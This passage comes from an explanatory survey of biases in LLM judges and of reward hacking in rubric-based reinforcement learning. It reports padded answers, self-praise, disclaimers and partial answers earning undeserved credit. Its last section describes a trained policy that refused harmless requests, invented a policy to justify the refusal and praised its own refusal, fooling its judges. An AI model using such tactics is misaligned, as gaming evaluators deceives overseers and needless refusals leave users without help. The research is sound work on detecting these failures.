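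To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the first and last terms add up to 0.2 for some instruction, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted probability of a win is 69%, compared with 55% without the length term.

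The adjustment removes most of the effect of asking for longer or shorter answers. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The adjusted figures are 41.9% and 51.6%. Some of the remaining penalty for concise answers may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. On the leaderboard, a Mistral model tuned by Snorkel had scored 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4, with answers more than twice as long. After the adjustment, they scored 30.0% and 30.2%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

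A developer can still game the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the few that compared well with the baseline and were about as long. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the target length for a Llama 3 8B model's answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

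Extra terms for headings, bold text or lists would adjust for formatting in the same way. Each term also removes credit for any benefit of that feature, so choosing the terms means judging what should count as quality.

### Length in recent judges

Findings conflict on whether length affects recent judges' verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026 from 21 judges from nine providers. The judges ranged from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. On 2,391 MT-Bench answer pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The team recommends that developers who use a standard pairwise prompt stop prioritizing length bias.

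*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) rewrote answers and got a different result. Making the better answer wordier shifted the verdicts of all five 2026 LLM judges enough to count as a bias.

The rewriting test is the better evidence, because the MT-Bench pairs differ in content as well as length. If the longer answers in that set are often weaker, a judge's bias towards length and its lower scores for weak answers could offset each other, leaving a correlation near zero. The correlations are also smaller than the 0.02 or so that chance would typically produce with that many pairs if length had no effect, so the way the team calculated them may play a part. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one prompt, and they turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could.

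The direction of the bias varies between judges too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which the longer answer only added padding. Three of its five judges favoured the padded answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated, so that the longer one was more complete, all five judges picked the longer one at least 88% of the time. If the study had used only the truncated pairs, the judges that favour length regardless of content would have looked accurate.

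Judges that grade answers about images have the same weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier answer with the same meaning swayed them more easily than a change in the order of the answers.

### Formatting and tone

Dubois and colleagues say that lists, as well as length, can sway LLM judges. A researcher can isolate a list's effect by removing the bullets and keeping the words. Tone is harder to isolate, because an assured answer may deserve more trust. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a short marker, such as one about popular opinion or authority, to an otherwise unchanged answer. The judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points on average, depending on the marker, while human raters found the answers equivalent.

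*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that changes in sentiment and appeals to authority still affect 2026 judges. Some sentiment rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so about 90% of the variation in changed verdicts came from the prompt and little came from the judge. A policy that finds an effective rewrite for one judge could therefore probably use it on others.

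Most of the evidence on self-praise comes from training. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), several teams that trained policies with rubric judges have reported that the policies learned self-praise and flattery, among other tricks. Those runs involved many biases at once, so they don't show how many points a sentence of self-praise adds to an ordinary judge's score.

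### Order of presentation

Swapping the order of the two answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues measured how often this happened on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. They also measured test–retest reliability by giving each judge the same prompts several times. In the table, a reliability of 1 means the judge gave the same verdicts every time.

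| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
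| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Mean of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% | 0.944 |

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the study and also the one most affected by the order of the answers on MT-Bench. Getting the same verdict from it twice therefore doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the content. Minimax M2.7 changes its verdicts almost as often when the answers swap places, but it is the least repeatable judge, so some of its changes are probably noise.

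The study also measures how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50% over both orders. This ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because without ties, a judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped could depart from 50% by at most 9.5 points. MT-Bench judges may declare a tie, which could explain the discrepancy, but the swap rates are easier to interpret.

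*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 judges. The table supports this for the two strongest judges, but GPT-5.4 still changed about one verdict in ten.

Grading every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a consistent preference for one position, but it takes twice as many judgments. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair becomes a tie and any real preference is lost. In Awuni and colleagues' study, which used older open models, 55.4% of pairs ended this way. Answer order can also distort benchmark scores. The standard program for RewardBench, a third test in Norman and colleagues' study, puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order.

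The order of the answers matters less in training than the other features do. If the program that runs the judge shuffles the answers, a policy can't control where its answer appears, so errors caused by order are random and mostly cancel out over many groups.

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels and found that a judge's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. They warn that raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84.8% of MT-Bench pairs, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.49. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If people chose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often, correcting 84.8% for chance would give about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the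 84.8% leaves out.

### A judge's preference for its own family

To find out whether a judge favours its own writing, it isn't enough to count how often it ranks itself first, because its answers may really be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The team measured the bias as the gap between two ranks:

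$$\text{bias} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

The first term is the average rank that the other judges give a model's answer, and the second is the rank that the model gives its own answer, with 1 the best. If the seven other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1. The average bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the panel ranked low. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so the bias doesn't depend on seeing a name. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

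This measure removes differences in quality but not differences of opinion. A model that recommends a certain drug as the best treatment will also give high ranks to answers that recommend the same drug. This makes the comparison less fair, but the model isn't favoring those answers because it wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which uses questions the judge got wrong and compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because a judge may accept any model's wrong answer to a question that is hard for the judge.

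The preference can extend to other models from the judge's family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open model families compare answers by other models, and calculated each family's average share of the votes. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, while the other three judges gave it 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other three gave it 0.421. Each judge therefore gave its own family about 0.076 more than the others did. Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its average for the other families would overstate Qwen's bias at 0.160 (0.620 against 0.460) and hide Yi's (0.497 against 0.501), because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, enough to change rankings between closely matched models. Older judges varied more. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5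 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to the text it was grading, and words from its own family were about twice as probable on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. The distinction matters under GRPO, which compares a group of answers from the same policy. A fixed bonus for the policy's family would cancel out because every answer would receive it, but a bonus for predictable text would vary between answers and could move the policy towards the judge's style.

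### When readers share the judge's taste

A judge may be right to reward some formatting, since headings help readers find things. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed people's votes in Compar:IA, a French site where users compare chatbots. After adjustment for the model and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, which means winning about 54% of the time in an otherwise even contest. The odds were 9% higher for headings and 7% higher for lists. Readers seem to like formatting, though only mildly. These are associations, since people voted on different answers rather than two versions of the same one.

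A study can separate a legitimate preference from a bias by showing people the same two versions that the judge sees. If people prefer the formatted version 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 90% of the time, formatting has value but the judge overrates it by 30 percentage points. *Inside the Unfair Judge* took this approach with an equivalence test, which checks whether the raters' scores were close enough to rule out a meaningful difference. Passing such a test is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which could happen because the study was too small. People's quick votes are also biased, so for some tasks it might be better to measure whether readers can find and remember what they need.

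A preference that judges share with people can still become a problem when models compete for a high score. AlpacaEval's designers at first didn't correct for length because people in their data had similar preferences. Developers then used length to raise their scores in ways that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not have worked on people. Similarly, a judge may keep raising the score as more text is put in bold, even though a reader who likes a few bold words doesn't want the whole page in bold.

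### Training with a known bias

In an ordinary training run, a rising score could reflect better answers, a bias or both. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment that separates the two. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main runs, half of the clean judge's scale from 0 to 1. The features were particular words, a fixed three-part format, a friendly tone and self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains questions about health. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The clean judge may have biases of its own, but in a small check its scores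 differed from human ones by 0.095 on average.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. In these runs the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step when the share of high-scoring answers with the feature and the gap between the two scores had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

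| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Suppose 5% of successful answers contain self-praise and 10% of unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 5 to 95 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is about 0.47. If the ratio is above 1, the feature tends to accompany success, so training makes it more common along with the good answers, even without the bonus. If the ratio is well below 1, the clean score discourages the feature,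 and the policy takes longer to discover the bonus.

This explanation fits the late onset of self-praise, but the evidence for a general rule is weak because there are only six runs, and both runs with a low odds ratio involve the same feature. Wang and colleagues say the relation holds for other bonus sizes, but their detailed figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, wording on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet its onset came earlier (step 133 against step 316). The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0.

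The odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy produces the feature, which is part of what Lyu and colleagues' exposure measures. The two runs without exploitation were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to exploit them, and that longer training might have changed the outcome.

A smaller bonus delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. For the wording bias on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. GRPO normalises scores within each group, which helps explain why even a modest bias can be exploited. If all the answers in a group have equal clean scores, those with the favoured word get the same advantage as if they were the only correct ones, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05. The size of the bonus matters only when the clean scores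 differ, because a larger bonus can outweigh larger differences in quality.

Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. Only the three-part format spread slowly, probably because it is hard for a small model to produce. When the team asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

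### How the hacked models did on other tests

Wang and colleagues then ran the trained models on separate benchmarks. IFBench tests instruction following, and in Arena-Hard an LLM judge compares pairs of answers to general requests. A dash marks a combination without exploitation.

| Reward in training | VerInstruct model: IFBench | VerInstruct model: Arena-Hard | HealthBench model: HealthBench | HealthBench model: Arena-Hard |
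|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for wording | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Bonus for tone | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

Every hacked model did worse on its own subject than the model trained with the clean judge. Self-praise did the most damage, leaving both models well below the untrained one. Wording and tone had milder effects on HealthBench, where those two models still improved slightly on the untrained one but missed most of the gain from clean training.

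Arena-Hard scores would not have shown much of this. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 there, two points above the model trained with the clean judge, although it was almost ten points worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the models had learned to satisfy. That is plausible, but the self-praising HealthBench model lost points on Arena-Hard, and with one run per setting, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. On WritingBench, the hacked models scored between 3.3 and 4.0, compared with 4.5 for the untrained model and 4.4 and 4.1 for the two models with clean training.

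A developer without a clean judge has to find the exploit in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each run, without telling it about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed which feature was spreading and searched for the step at which it began to spread quickly. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the format run, where the feature spread slowly. A simpler monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time flagged nothing in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and is recognizable as a problem only when nearly every later answer has one.

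## Rubric rewards and stronger judges

Developers usually try to reduce a judge's biases by giving it a rubric, which replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones, or by using a better judge. Both help, but policies have learned to exploit rubric rewards, and one small policy learned to fool two much stronger models.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge gives each criterion *k* a mark *g*<sub>k</sub>, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight *w* that the answer earns:

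$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some criteria describe a fault, in which case the answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

The rubric below comes from the medical training data of Gunjal and colleagues, with the wording shortened. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends all 780, while another recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation.

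| Criterion | Weight in the dataset | Weight in training | Full dose, with calculation | Small dose, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 at first | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
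| Says that the blood values call for caution | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

With the weights in the dataset, the full-dose answer earns 11 of 23 points (0.48) and the small-dose answer 10 (0.43), so the riskier answer gets the higher reward. In training, Gunjal and colleagues instead used a fixed weight for each type of criterion, which gives the full-dose answer 0.45 and the small-dose answer 0.49. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the choice of weights would determine which one became more probable, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

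### Rubrics against a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with the simplest alternative, in which the judge reads an answer and rates it from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. (These are relative gains, so 31% means going from a score of 20 to about 26.)

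In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than marking each criterion and adding up the weights. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer to the question contains. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria.

Another experiment supports this reading. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions after training on other questions from the same benchmark.

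| What the judge used to rate an answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the gain from the best rubric. Rubrics helped a weak judge most. They raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B as the judge, but barely changed it with Qwen-14B.

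In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and also graded the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini would therefore have earned both high rewards and high HealthBench scores. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge that gives the reward (the training judge) from the judges that measure progress (the reference judges). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and an otherwise identical run used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI that costs more to run. The reference judges were three frontier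 models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward.

Every 25 steps, the team graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions and looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. These show what the policy has just learned to get credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

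$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200, and the reference judges unanimously reject criteria with a total weight of 90, the exploitation rate is 45%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one reference judge accepts it.

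| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger policies wrote better answers but exploited the judge to a similar degree.

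The exploitation rate can rise because the policy is collecting more undeserved credit, or because it is running out of real improvements, which makes undeserved credit a larger share of the new credit. The reference judges' scores help to interpret the rise. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, their score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. This suggests that most of the real improvement came in the first half of training.

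The reference judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The three reference judges scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the reference judges' error. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, about five points lower, yet it was a far worse reward. As with the judges that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of how well the judge would work in training.

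### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types of similar size.

In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, if a criterion asks for three symptoms with an explanation of each, the judge may accept a list with no explanations.

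In 35% of these cases, the judge filled in something the answer only implied. For example, a criterion may require the answer to recommend a scan and say why the patient needs it. An answer that recommends the scan without giving the reason can pass because the judge can supply the reason. Judges that compare answers with a reference make a similar mistake when they complete an unfinished answer.

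In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related statement in place of the required one. One criterion in the data requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge that matches only the topic would accept a general remark that blood volume changes.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A better judge apparently makes the same kinds of mistake less often. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones could therefore help whichever judge is used, because it would leave less room for partial answers to earn full credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

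### Checking for real gains

The medical runs were also tested independently on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

According to the paper's text, the policy trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the paper's figures give about 19%. Although this policy exploited its judge, it still finished well above the untrained model, so the weak reward was useful, and it would have been more useful if training had stopped at step 200.

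Finding that point normally requires expensive reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how close the policy has come to answering as if it could see the rubric:

1. The team puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and has it write ten answers to each test question.
2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric still in the prompt.
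3. It computes the same quantity for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the value without the rubric minus the value with it, averaged over all the answers.

If an answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric.

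Those answers are a good target. In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without seeing it. The gap's correlation with the reference judges' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell. Its peak was always within 100 steps of the reference judges' peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run.

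The method compares the policy with a version of itself that is writing to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

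The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average ratings for the medical test questions and for HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics came from outside the training data.

| Quality | Medical test, untrained | Medical test, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
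| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

After training, the model's answers were more complete but worse in most other respects. On the medical test, their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

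Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that give credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%.

Under such a rubric, adding text nearly always raises the expected reward. If a further sentence has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the weight, it adds one percentage point on average. It can't undo credit for a fact already stated, and if it is false or irrelevant, it doesn't lower the reward unless some criterion covers that particular fault. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer needs, but it is much harder to list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might contain.

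The changes during training fit this account. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. However, within each question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims of every kind, and the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to the number of criteria met. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more, rather than because it became less knowledgeable. The additional errors still matter to a patient who acts on one of them.

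### Whether to believe the judges without a rubric

The judges without a rubric have biases too, and their instructions favoured the untrained model. They had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Factual correctness was defined largely by the number of errors, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating. The judges also had to rate conciseness, one of five qualities, before giving an overall score. A prompt that stressed thoroughness might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model, or none.

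A general bias toward short answers is an unlikely explanation, though, because LLM judges with a length bias more often favour long ones. All three judges, from different companies, also rated the trained model lower on factual correctness and relevance.

The HealthBench results suggest that the effect is real but smaller on other tests. On HealthBench, the majority verdicts with and without a rubric agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% on the medical test. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.23 points. Answers grew by two thirds, whereas they nearly tripled on the medical test. HealthBench's own rubrics are also more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults.

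No human readers compared the two sets of answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that the rising rubric score reflected better coverage but not changes in length, relevance or errors.

Adding criteria that penalize faults helps only if they target the right faults. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without the "pitfall" criteria in their rubrics. They suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Their instructions told the rubric-writing model to begin each pitfall with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A penalty for not mentioning something rewards adding it, so many of these criteria probably also encouraged longer answers.

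### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring makes a safer reward. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to reason first, by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for policies trained on general requests, and GPT-OSS-120B graded those policies on 1,000 other requests.

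The table shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement) and how GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies trained with each judge late in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
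| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High |

Every policy eventually earned almost the maximum reward from its own training judge. When the training judge didn't reason, the score the policy received from GPT-OSS-120B rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote a rubric for each request, and giving these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge improved its agreement but didn't prevent reward hacking. That judge still gave one overall score, so the experiment doesn't test the weighted sum.

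With judges that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but the Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and claimed that a policy forbade them. It then made up a policy to fit the request, added text to suggest that its answer had ended, and followed this with a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The team read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

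GPT-OSS-120B did not detect that the policy was invented. In a published example, its reasoning treated the policy as genuine and concluded that the refusal deserved a 9. The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and the team added others aimed at this exact pattern, but they didn't work.

GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, didn't detect this either. Arena-Hard-V2 is a newer version of the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues' self-praising model had also done well. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On difficult general requests, it scored 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, almost level with o3 on both. It also invented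 extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning judges is more effective at raising GPT-OSS-120B's scores, and that the resulting policies expose a weakness in LLM judges generally. The first finding can be read less favourably, because a judge that has learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B probably makes the same mistakes and so overrates the same outputs. When the training judge had not learned that reasoning, only that judge overrated the policies' outputs, and GPT-OSS-120B's scores revealed the problem. A reference judge is useful only if its errors differ from the training judge's, and training one to reason like the other removes much of that difference.

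Reasoning seemed to make the judges harder to exploit, at least for a time. When the team trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason in about 43, 200 or 980 tokens, longer reasoning gave better agreement, and the policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judges showed the worst reward hacking. But the scores used to compare the policies came from GPT-OSS-120B, so a high score could mean either that a policy writes well or that it has learned to fool both judges.

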